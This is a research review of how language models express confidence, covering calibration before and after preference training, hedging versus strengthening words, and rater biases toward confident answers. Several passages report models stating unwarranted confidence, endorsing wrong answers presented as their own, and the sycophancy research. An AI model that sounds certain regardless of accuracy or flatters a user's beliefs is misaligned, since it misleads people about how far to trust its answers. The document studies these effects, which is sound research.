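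Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often full of doubts and corrections. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether these expressed doubts match the model's confidence at each step. They tested seven models, including reasoning models and ordinary ones for comparison, on five datasets covering mathematics, science, law and other subjects.

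Comparing repeated samples step by step is difficult because two chains of reasoning for the same question may share no steps. Gani and colleagues fixed the reasoning up to a given step, drew ten continuations from that point, and counted how many were consistent with the original step. They added two other estimates of confidence. One measures how strongly the model's probabilities favour a few candidates for the next token, the unit of text a model generates. The other combines token probabilities with the model's internal activations and carries some confidence from earlier steps to later ones.

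How closely decisiveness tracked confidence in the same text depended on how confidence was estimated. Across individual steps, the rank correlation between the two was 0.45 when confidence was estimated from next-token probabilities, 0.21 from activations, and 0.16 from sampling. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B's average decisiveness was 0.55, while its average confidence was 0.61 by next-token probabilities, 0.70 by sampling, and 0.82 by activations. Its wording was therefore about right by the first estimate but much too cautious by the last.

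Some of this disagreement comes from scaling. The raw score from next-token probabilities has no upper limit, so the researchers divided it by 8, a number chosen from preliminary data, and capped the result at 1. A different divisor would change every gap between that estimate and the confidence expressed in the wording. The rank correlations are safer evidence because they depend only on order, so the choice of divisor affects them much less.

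Gani and colleagues also report a modified score, cMFG*, which averages only over the range of confidence that a model uses and is not comparable with cMFG. Their two main reasoning models, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged between 0.66 and 0.78 on cMFG*, depending on the estimate. The problem with the baseline is worse for this score. By the author's calculation, if a model's confidence were spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 and it worded every answer to convey 0.8, its cMFG* would be 0.90.

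Their most informative experiment compares Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with versions that others had fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after fine-tuning, while its confidence rose slightly on both estimates used. Qwen's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58. Its confidence rose from 0.91 to 0.93 on one estimate and fell from 0.91 to 0.82 on the other, a much smaller drop than in its decisiveness. The tuned models wrote around nine or ten times as much, with far more hesitation and self-questioning. They seem to have picked up hesitant wording from the examples without becoming correspondingly less confident.

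These results concern the reasoning, which users may not read, not the final answer, but they show that a model can learn hedging as a style. Prompts that asked for faithful wording left the average score almost unchanged.

### Whether faithfulness is the right target

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* makes the fullest case for faithfulness as a goal. Yona, Geva and Matias start by noting that a model that declines whenever it is unsure loses some correct answers. Even with a confidence signal at the top of the published range, an AUROC of 0.85, the model would lose about 28% of its correct answers by cutting its error rate from 25% to 5%. The loss drops below 5% only when the AUROC is at least 0.95.

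They propose that models hedge uncertain answers instead of declining to give them. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Declining to give any of them avoids 40 errors but loses 60 correct answers. Hedging them all keeps the correct answers and warns the reader that any of them could be wrong. On this view, a hallucination is an error stated with confidence, so a properly hedged error is instead a hypothesis for the reader to check. As in the 2024 study, they argue that hedging this way requires knowing only the model's own confidence, not whether the answer is true.

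A model can be consistently wrong, so consistency is not belief, let alone knowledge. The three authors accept this objection and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can correct. But their example with the 100 answers depends on the assumption that 60% confidence goes with 60% accuracy. Where that assumption fails, faithful hedges are much less useful to the reader. QwQ-32B answered 11% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly, while its average confidence, estimated by sampling, was 0.70. The comparison is rough because that estimate measures the stability of individual steps, not of the final answer. Still, wording that matched it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast of accuracy.

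Training can also make a model's answers more consistent without changing what it knows. Its measured confidence then goes up, and firmer wording becomes faithful even though no more of the answers are right. A developer could thus improve faithfulness by changing the confidence and leaving the hedges alone. Both the wording and the confidence differed when Gani and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a model built on the same base but trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The second model had more decisive wording but lower confidence by next-token probabilities, and its faithfulness score (cMFG*) was about 0.79 on two datasets, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 for Qwen3-8B.

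A good match between a model's hedging and the consistency of its answers doesn't establish that the model draws on its own confidence when it hedges. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives the example of a model that has learned to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare. Answers about rare things tend to be less consistent, so this model could score well just by recognizing such questions. Yona, Geva and Matias therefore call for causal tests that change a model's internal state and check whether its wording changes too.

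A defender of faithfulness can reply that the measure doesn't need the word "belief". Read literally, a faithful "I'm confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I'm not sure" means that it might well give a conflicting one, which anyone can check by repeating the question. But estimates of the model's confidence disagree, and each supports a different reading of "confident". Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may have no single internal signal of uncertainty for its words to express. Someone who asks for faithful hedges therefore has to say which behaviour the hedges should predict.

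Disagreement among a model's samples is more useful than agreement to a reader who wants to know whether an answer is correct. If a question has one right answer and the samples split evenly between two incompatible ones, an answer drawn at random from them can be right at most half the time, so a hedge that faithfully reports the split is also justified by the facts. When all the samples agree, the shared answer may still be wrong. A reader therefore has good reason to check an answer when the model faithfully expresses doubt, but much weaker reason to skip the check when it faithfully expresses confidence.

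## Comparisons of models before and after preference training

Most of the models in the studies so far had already gone through preference training, so their missing and misplaced hedges could come from an earlier stage of training. Comparing models before and after preference training gives some idea of what it changes. The comparisons show fairly clearly that it can make a model's probabilities less well calibrated. There is less evidence that it also changes hedging, and that evidence comes from models released in 2023 or earlier.

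### The switch from hedges to strengtheners

Zhou and colleagues compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They classed davinci as a base model, text-davinci-002 as a model with supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies), and text-davinci-003 as a model with RLHF. They reused the prompts from their larger survey and counted the hedges and strengtheners in the answers. The first two models used more hedges than strengtheners, while text-davinci-003 used more strengtheners. The LLaMA-2 base models also used more hedges, and their chat versions used more strengtheners, except for the smallest chat model, LLaMA-2 7B, which still used more hedges.

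In the GPT-3 family, strengtheners outnumbered hedges only in the RLHF model, while the model with only supervised fine-tuning still used more hedges. This suggests that RLHF caused the change. The LLaMA-2 comparison adds little evidence because its chat models had gone through both stages, and it includes no model with only supervised fine-tuning.

Even the GPT-3 comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the three models were separate commercial releases and OpenAI may have changed other things between them. Base models also respond differently to prompts because they continue the text they are given. If the prompt tells a base model to "incorporate a hedge or a strengthener", it may repeat words from the instruction or write another exam question. Nearly all the prompts asked for reasoning or markers, so the reversal mostly concerns which markers the models chose when prompted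 to use some, and is weak evidence about their ordinary answers.

The counts also don't account for accuracy. If text-davinci-003 got more questions right than its predecessors, it should have used more strengtheners, and part of the reversal would be an improvement. The full survey showed that finished models overused strengtheners, but the counts don't show whether the base models used them any better.

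### Probabilities before and after

There is more evidence on the probabilities that models assign to possible answers, which users rarely see. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, reports that large base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they only have to pick a lettered option, but that accuracy and calibration both got much worse when the last option was replaced with "none of the above". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models are also calibrated over the meanings of their answers, including those with a billion parameters or fewer.

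The Anthropic researchers also tested models after RLHF, and these looked badly miscalibrated. They were not surprised, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. A simple case shows how this differs from learning to predict text. Suppose 70% of the texts that contain a question answer it with A, and the rest answer it with B. If the model gives A a probability of p, its expected loss in predicting those texts is

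−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Now suppose a reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. The expected reward is p, which is highest at p = 1. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, so p stops short of 1, but nothing in the reward itself favours 0.7.

The miscalibration in Anthropic's models was easy to reduce. The researchers adjusted the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a probability distribution. A temperature of T changes each option's probability pᵢ to

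pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The researchers used a temperature of T = 2.5, at which a model that had given one option 97% and three others 1% each would give the first about 68%. This one setting largely fixed calibration on three evaluations. Changing the temperature keeps the options in the same order, so RLHF seems to have distorted the scale of these models' confidence while preserving much of the information in it. The researchers described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature change cannot repair.

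Later comparisons also found that calibration got worse. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 are a standard example, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites them as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities. The probabilities also generally became less useful for selecting the answers most likely to be right, and rescaling them would do little to fix that.

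The models in these before-and-after pairs usually differ in supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* separates the two effects by comparing three released models: the base model Mistral-7B, a Zephyr model made from it by supervised fine-tuning, and a Zephyr model also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a reward model. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss, which a model minimises by matching the true frequencies (as in the 70% example), while DPO does not use one.

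This is the best evidence that preference training itself can cause the damage, although it comes from only one model family and one method. It also means that preference training may cause the problem with faithfulness scores, which can rise when a model's answers become more consistent but no more accurate.

Another possible cause is the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Instruction-tuned models are released for following requests, usually after supervised fine-tuning and some preference training. The average calibration error of the models' probabilities on MMLU was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned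 models without the template, and 0.22 with it. Training therefore accounted for most of the increase in error. Without the template, the increase ranged from 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.32 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

### Confidence that models state

Tian and colleagues complicated this picture by asking five RLHF-trained models how confident they were. To estimate each model's probabilities, a form of intrinsic confidence, they drew ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a number and, in a separate prompt, as a phrase from a list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They took the probability for each phrase from a survey of 123 people.

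The table gives the calibration error on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science exam questions (SciQ). Tian and colleagues say their formula squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so the figures are best compared with one another.

| Model | TriviaQA: samples | TriviaQA: number | TriviaQA: phrase | SciQ: samples | SciQ: number | SciQ: phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.062 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.166 |
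| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.148 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.085 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.238 |
| Llama-2 70B chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.179 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.071 |

A third dataset, TruthfulQA, tests common misconceptions. Across all three datasets, confidence stated as a number was better calibrated than confidence estimated from samples in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and confidence stated as a phrase was better calibrated in 11. Calibration improved further when the models were asked for several guesses with a probability for each. With four guesses, ChatGPT's calibration error on SciQ fell from 0.234 to 0.065.

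Stated confidence was often better calibrated than confidence estimated from samples, but on SciQ it wasn't consistently better for identifying which answers to trust. Tian and colleagues scored how accurate a model's answers remain as one keeps only the more confident ones (higher is better). On SciQ, ChatGPT scored 0.752 with sample-based confidence and 0.744 with stated confidence. Claude 1's score fell from 0.786 to 0.663.

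Tian and colleagues measured stated confidence only in models that had already undergone RLHF. Their results show that it can be better calibrated than probabilities estimated from sampled answers, but not that RLHF improved it. Ulmer and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as showing that stated confidence becomes better calibrated after RLHF.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured calibration before and after instruction tuning. They tested three pairs of models with seven or eight billion parameters on three multiple-choice datasets. They took each model's most probable option as its answer, then asked the model for the probability that this answer was correct. After tuning, the calibration error of the probabilities the models assigned to their answers rose in all nine comparisons, but the calibration error of their stated confidence fell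 in six.

The figures for Llama 3.1 8B may explain why the two can move in opposite directions. They are percentages, with the base model first and the tuned model second.

| Dataset | Answers right | Average stated confidence | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 33.0 → 8.5 | 8.0 → 8.5 |
| MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 | 0.5 → 5.9 |
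| CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 |

The base model's average stated confidence was slightly under 50% on every dataset, and the tuned model's was slightly over 90%. Neither average changed much with the difficulty of the questions. Tuning improved calibration on ARC-Easy because 90% happens to be closer than 49% to the model's accuracy there, and worsened it on MMLU because 90% is further away. This improvement doesn't show that the model's confidence has become better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

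Tuning raised average stated confidence in all nine comparisons, but it didn't always produce overconfidence. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence averaged 39.0% on CommonsenseQA, but it answered 82.5% of the questions correctly. Proskurina and colleagues did not reproduce Tian and colleagues' 2023 finding that stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities. In the tuned models, stated confidence had a higher calibration error than the probabilities in eight comparisons and an equal one in the ninth. Proskurina and colleagues' models were much smaller than most of those in the 2023 study, and their questions came with answer options.

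Other comparisons found that tuning made stated confidence less well calibrated. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The calibration error of stated confidence averaged 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for instruction-tuned ones. But the researchers gave the base models two worked examples and the tuned models written formatting instructions. Some of the difference may therefore come from the prompts, especially since they also found that prompt design shifts stated confidence.

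Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an even larger increase when they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, from an average error of 0.39 in base models to 0.61 in tuned models with the chat template. They asked about each of the four answer options, including the three wrong ones. A model that claimed 90% confidence in every option would have an error of 0.65 on this test, even if it usually picked the right answer when allowed to choose. The result shows that tuned models readily endorse wrong answers presented as their own, but it is weaker evidence about their confidence in answers they would actually give. When the researchers attributed the same answers to the user, the models' confidence fell by an average of 18 percentage points when expressed as a percentage and 27 when expressed as a label such as "high".

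*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports better calibration in models that reason at length before answering, and in Qwen3 with its thinking mode on. To test whether this required special training, the researchers gave ordinary models three examples of slow reasoning written by another model. Calibration improved on both datasets and all three measures. Someone comparing training stages can therefore mistake an effect of longer reasoning for an effect of training. Tian and colleagues had found no benefit from asking for step-by-step reasoning, so the kind of reasoning may also matter.

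### Markers in the training text

Models might also learn to sound certain before any preference training. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction-tuning datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Strengtheners outnumbered hedges in all but Tülu 3. A model fine-tuned on such replies could copy their confident style even if no rater had preferred it. However, in every dataset except Aya, most markers were neutral or ambiguous, so the comparison between strengtheners and hedges covers only a minority of the markers.

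Ulmer and colleagues also counted markers in several kinds of ordinary text, such as news articles, books and Reddit comments, and found that the mix varied by source. Markers that were common in these texts also tended to be common in six commercial models' answers to MMLU questions, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.33 and 0.53. They caution that they don't know whether the models had trained on these texts. Common English words are likely to be common in any large sample of English, so some correlation would appear even if the models had learned from other text.

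The GPT-3 comparison is some evidence against instruction data as the main cause, since hedges still outnumbered strengtheners in text-davinci-002 after supervised fine-tuning. But OpenAI's fine-tuning data may have differed from the public datasets that Ulmer and colleagues examined, and one model is weak evidence about others. For LLaMA-2, either supervised fine-tuning or preference training could have produced the change. Both could also contribute, since instruction data could teach a model which markers to use and preference training could change how often it uses them.

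Ulmer and colleagues asked the six models 250 trivia questions while assigning them roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. In settings with a strict hierarchy, the models almost always added an expression of confidence, while in the neutral setting most used only words, only numbers or neither. The questions were identical across settings, but the calibration of both words and numbers changed drastically. Frequency alone cannot explain these differences within the same model. A difference between two training stages could likewise come partly from how each model responds to its role in the prompt.

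### Isolating the effect

Preference training accounts for a substantial share of the miscalibration in models' probabilities, at least in the Zephyr models, where supervised fine-tuning alone did much less harm. Instruction tuning as a whole raises stated confidence, but the studies of paired models can't show how much each stage contributes. The GPT-3 comparison makes preference training a plausible cause of the shift from hedges towards strengtheners. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues make this explanation more credible by citing evidence that reward models score confident responses higher regardless of correctness. Preference training's share of the shift can't be reliably estimated, though, because the comparison covers three commercial models with unknown differences and the reward-model evidence doesn't measure that share.

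A clean test would compare three copies of a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The first would receive ordinary preference training, and the second the same amount of further supervised training on the same prompts. The third would receive preference training on pairs of answers that carry the same confidence marker or none, so that raters' choices could not directly favour one level of confidence. If only the first copy lost its hedges, the likely cause would be raters' preferences about wording. If the third lost them too, some other effect of preference training would be responsible.

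The copies would then need to answer the same open-ended questions, with the same template, sampling temperature and allowance for reasoning, and without being asked to hedge. Because training can also change the answers, researchers would need to compare the wording where all the copies give the same answer, a control Proskurina and colleagues used when they studied the variety of models' explanations. For each copy, the researchers would record how often hedged and unhedged answers were right and how consistently the copy repeated them. They could also give every copy the same claim in hedged and plain form and compare the probabilities it assigns to each. This would reveal a change in style even where the copy's choice of answer had not changed.

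## How raters judge confident and hedged answers

If preference training makes models hedge less, the most obvious possible cause is that raters prefer confident wording. Raters tend to score assertive answers above cautious ones, and they notice fewer of the errors in assertive answers. But in the main experiment on this question, the cautious answers differed in content as well as tone, so tone alone may not explain the ratings. In large preference datasets, hedged texts lose only slightly more often than they win, and that may be because the hedged answers are worse.

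### An experiment with hidden instructions

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers by adding instructions, hidden from the raters, to some of the prompts. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. One instruction told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it didn't know the topic. Another asked for an authoritative, persuasive answer from someone very knowledgeable. Two more asked for simple or technical language. The models produced 1,500 answers in total.

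Three groups of crowdworkers then judged the answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another checked for errors, and the third scored assertiveness and complexity. No worker could do more than one of these tasks, so rating an answer's assertiveness could not influence the same worker's quality score. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error, because the hidden instructions might have changed how many errors the answers actually contained.

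The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error. A misstatement here means the answer changed or misrepresented something in the prompt, such as a fact in the article it was summarising.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Misstatements: crowd | Misstatements: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
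| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Technical language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Crowd raters found the most factual errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones, whereas the researchers found the fewest in the cautious answers and about twice as many in the authoritative ones. The crowd raters undercounted errors in every condition, by 5 points for cautious answers and 22 for authoritative ones. Technical language did not affect their counts of factual errors in this way.

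The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. That left little time to check for several kinds of error, and some workers may have skipped checks because an answer sounded confident. But lack of time to search can't be the whole explanation. The crowd also missed more misstatements in authoritative answers, and workers could spot those by comparing the answer with the prompt on the screen. The pattern held even for repetition, which takes no outside knowledge to notice. The researchers found it in 10.5% of the authoritative answers and the crowd in 1.2%.

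The researchers' own percentages match counts of 14 factual errors in 57 authoritative answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. With samples this small, chance alone would produce such a difference more than one time in ten, so it is not certain that the authoritative answers really contained more errors. The crowd's figures come from a few hundred answers per instruction, and the gap between 7.1% and 2.2% is much harder to attribute to chance. The differences between authoritative answers and those with no extra instruction are weaker in both sets of figures, so the experiment's firmest result is the contrast between cautious and authoritative answers.

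### Liking confident answers and missing their errors

The quality scores followed the same pattern as the error counts. Hosking and colleagues found that cautious answers scored lowest of all. Compared with answers written without extra instructions, authoritative answers scored slightly higher, while cautious answers scored lower by a wider margin.

Raters may favor confident answers because they like the tone or because they miss the errors, and these two biases would harm training in different ways. A rater who likes a confident tone rewards it in right and wrong answers alike, which teaches a model to sound sure about everything. Asking raters to judge only the facts should reduce this bias, but it would not help with raters who overlook errors in confident answers, because they would still judge some wrong answers to be correct.

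A simple model shows why the overlooked errors are the more serious problem for calibration. Suppose a rater adds a bonus b for a confident tone and subtracts c on noticing an error. The rater notices the error in a wrong answer with probability s if the answer sounds confident and t if it sounds cautious. For an answer with a probability q of being wrong, confident wording earns on average

b + q × c × (t − s)

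more than cautious wording. If raters notice errors equally well in both, so that s = t, the advantage is b whatever the chance of error. If they notice fewer errors in confident answers, the advantage grows with q. With b = 0.2, c = 1, s = 0.1 and t = 0.6, sounding confident is worth 0.25 points on an answer that is 10% likely to be wrong and 0.6 points on one that is 80% likely to be wrong. The model would gain most from sounding sure exactly where it ought to hedge. To make hedging pay on doubtful answers, raters would have to notice confident errors more readily than cautious ones, or punish them harder.

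The values of s and t in this example are invented, but they are close to the ratios of the factual error rate reported by the crowd to that reported by the researchers, which are 9% for authoritative answers and 57% for cautious ones. These ratios are not true detection rates, because the crowd may have flagged different answers from the researchers and may have reported errors in cautious answers that weren't there.

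An earlier part of the study gives reason to suspect such false alarms. The researchers sometimes replaced an answer with one the same model had written for a different prompt. The workers knew to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, so the swap should not have changed how many factual errors they reported, but they reported more. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression of an answer, which then influences how they judge each error. If so, the two biases are connected, because a worker who dislikes a hesitant answer is also readier to find fault with its facts.

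The same part of the study suggests that factual errors lower an answer's score relatively little even when raters notice them. One group of workers marked ten types of error in 900 texts, and another scored the same texts for quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misstatements had much smaller effects. When workers checked for errors just before scoring quality, their scores followed the errors more closely, so part of the problem may be what developers ask raters to do.

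### What else differed between the answers

The hidden instructions changed the content of answers as well as their tone. Asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's larger Command model normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin, described how to make ordinary gin instead, and suggested looking at a recipe website. A rater who scored this answer lower was responding to worse content. The researchers also noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. This may explain why they found fewer errors in them, so cautious answers could contain fewer errors on average without having a lower error rate per claim.

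The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% of answers to 24%, and Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the error comparison. The cautious answers that remained may therefore have come from easier prompts, on which the models made fewer mistakes. The researchers report that including the refusals did not significantly change their conclusions.

The researchers' labels are also an imperfect standard, because the researchers knew what they were testing and could notice an answer's tone. They acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased and put "expert" in quotation marks. Still, if a confident tone had swayed them, they would have missed errors in the authoritative answers, and the measured gap would have been smaller.

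To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to show raters the same answers, both right and wrong, with "I think", with "I'm certain" and with no marker. Comparing scores across versions of the right answers would measure how much raters like confident wording, and comparing how often they caught the wrong ones would measure how much it keeps them from noticing errors. The hidden instructions don't isolate this effect because they produced answers that sounded ignorant or expert throughout, and a rater who dislikes an answer that sounds ignorant may not mind a single "probably".

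### The correlation with quality

Across the answers, the correlation with quality was 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues caution that the first correlation may arise because good answers strike people as more assertive. For example, a model that lacks information about making sloe gin has to write a vaguer recipe than one that has it.

The wording of the assertiveness question makes this more likely. The workers' form called the criterion "persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. A good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one even when both are equally assertive, so this wording alone would have produced some correlation with quality. Refusals, if included, could have strengthened the correlation, because a refusal is likely to score low on both. Hosking and colleagues state that they excluded refusals from the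 error comparison, but don't say whether they did so for the correlation.

The quality scores under the hidden instructions are better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers set the tone themselves. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tone from any effect the instructions had on content.

### The tentative result for Llama 2

Hosking and colleagues also asked whether RLHF had made a model more assertive. They plotted average quality against average assertiveness for each model under each instruction. At the same level of quality, Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than the other models, and the larger Command model sounded the least assertive. Llama 2 also changed its tone more than the other models did when instructed to. They take this as preliminary evidence that RLHF may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

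The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF because the models also came from different developers and differed in size and training data. Command had also learned from preference scores, though not through the kind of RLHF used for Llama 2, which scores the model's own new answers during training. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using human preferences. Blunsom and Bartolo worked at Cohere, Command's developer, which is another reason to want an independent test. The researchers also offer a more hopeful reading of the same plot, that answers can score well without sounding especially assertive.

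In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning against a reward model, in four runs with an unmodified reward. Before training, the model stated an average confidence of 0.81 in its answers to trivia questions, with a calibration error of 0.26. Afterwards the figures were 0.80 and 0.25, so the training had not made the model more confident. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and uncontrolled.

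This is only weak evidence against the earlier result. Lamparth and colleagues point out that their training was much shorter than Llama 2's, and that stating confidence as a number is different from using an assertive tone. The developer had also instruction-tuned the starting model, which may already have produced any shift there was to find.

### Hedges in preference datasets

Zhou and colleagues examined choices that raters had made when nobody was testing their reaction to tone. They searched the chosen and rejected texts in four datasets for hedges and strengtheners. Developers had used the datasets to train a public reward model. They contain comparisons of web-assisted answers, summaries, replies to instructions and conversations with an assistant.

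| Marker | Chosen texts containing it | Rejected texts containing it | Chosen share of all texts containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |

The last column follows from the other two because every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text. If markers were unrelated to the choices, that column would be 50%. Both kinds of marker were slightly but significantly more common in rejected texts. The researchers had expected a preference for strengtheners but did not find one.

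They also compared texts directly. Raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain ones. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against doubt, not in favour of certainty. The hedged texts' losses to texts with strengtheners support this, but plain texts also beat texts with strengtheners by 9%, the same margin as over hedged texts. The data fit a general preference for plain statements, with an extra penalty for doubt when the alternative expresses certainty. For a model learning from such choices, the safest wording would contain neither hedges nor strengtheners, which is how most models answer when nobody asks them to express confidence.

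All these differences are small. A plain text would beat a hedged one between 52 and 55 times in 100, depending on whether the 9% is in percentage points or a ratio. Few texts contain a marker.

### Were the hedged texts worse?

The audit does not take account of how good the texts were, and hedged answers are often worse. In the survey of deployed models by the same researchers, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of answers with strengtheners. Imagine a rater who ignores tone completely, always picks the right answer over a wrong one, and tosses a coin when both are right or both are wrong. Offered one answer of each kind from that survey, with the chances of being right independent of each other, this rater would choose the hedged answer with probability

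0.32 × 0.47 + ½ × (0.32 × 0.53 + 0.68 × 0.47) ≈ 0.40

Hedged texts in the preference data won 46 to 48 percent of comparisons against texts with strengtheners, which is more than the calculation predicts. The survey's accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions and may not hold for summaries or conversations. But the calculation shows that raters choosing better answers could explain the whole gap in the preference data. If the hedges in those datasets were as informative as the ones in the survey, raters who could recognise correct answers should have rejected hedged texts more often than they did.

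Other features of the audit could have hidden a stronger bias. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. If the chosen texts in the preference data were also longer, they had more room for hedges, which would have masked some of the penalty for hedging. The rules for finding markers came from answers to exam questions, and Zhou and colleagues warn that other kinds of text may need different rules. Random mistakes in finding markers would also shrink the measured differences. One dataset has "synthetic" in its title, which suggests that some of its choices may not have come from human raters.

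### Authoritative wording in 15,000 comparisons

A statistical model that includes both tone and quality can partly separate their effects. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, one of the collections Zhou and colleagues audited. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, including truthfulness, writing quality, relevance and authoritativeness. The prompt described authoritative answers as confident, commanding or forceful answers that "may not adequately express nuance".

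For each feature i, φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are level. The researchers then estimated a weight αᵢ for each feature in the formula

P(rater prefers A) = σ(Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons set aside for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of what raters chose. When the researchers repeated the analysis without part of the data or one of the features, authoritativeness was sometimes an even better predictor.

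No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Tone alone therefore decides few comparisons, which is consistent with the small differences in the audit. But the effects add up when an answer has several of these features, and an answer written to sound expert may well also sound more persuasive, better structured and more informative. A feature that raises the probability from 50% to 56% has a weight of about 0.24, and four such features together would raise it to about 72%.

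This analysis is less open than the audit to the objection that some answers were simply worse, because its formula includes truthfulness and relevance alongside tone. But it relies on GPT-4 to judge these features, and if a confident tone led GPT-4 to call a wrong answer truthful, the formula would attribute part of tone's effect to truthfulness. Sharma and colleagues checked the labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, but tone could mislead Claude 2 in the same way. Authoritative wording is also broader than the absence of hedges, since an answer can sound authoritative and still contain "probably".

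The same researchers tested more directly whether raters can tell a convincing falsehood from the truth. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a language model write two replies to a user who believed each one. One reply corrected the user with an explanation, and the other agreed persuasively. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Both replies argued their case, so the result provides little evidence about hedging, but it is relevant to the errors that the crowd missed in authoritative answers. Raters who can't check a claim have to go by how well the answer argues for it, so they can miss errors in persuasive answers.

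## Where raters reward caution and where they reward confidence

The small average penalty for hedges in preference data could hide larger, opposing preferences. Raters might like "this may be" in an answer about chest pain and dislike it in an answer about a film's release year. A model trained on their choices could then learn to hedge by topic instead of by how likely it is to be wrong. It would hedge often on sensitive questions and rarely, if ever, on obscure factual ones, where it may make more mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies covered here tests it directly, and the preference data support only parts of it.

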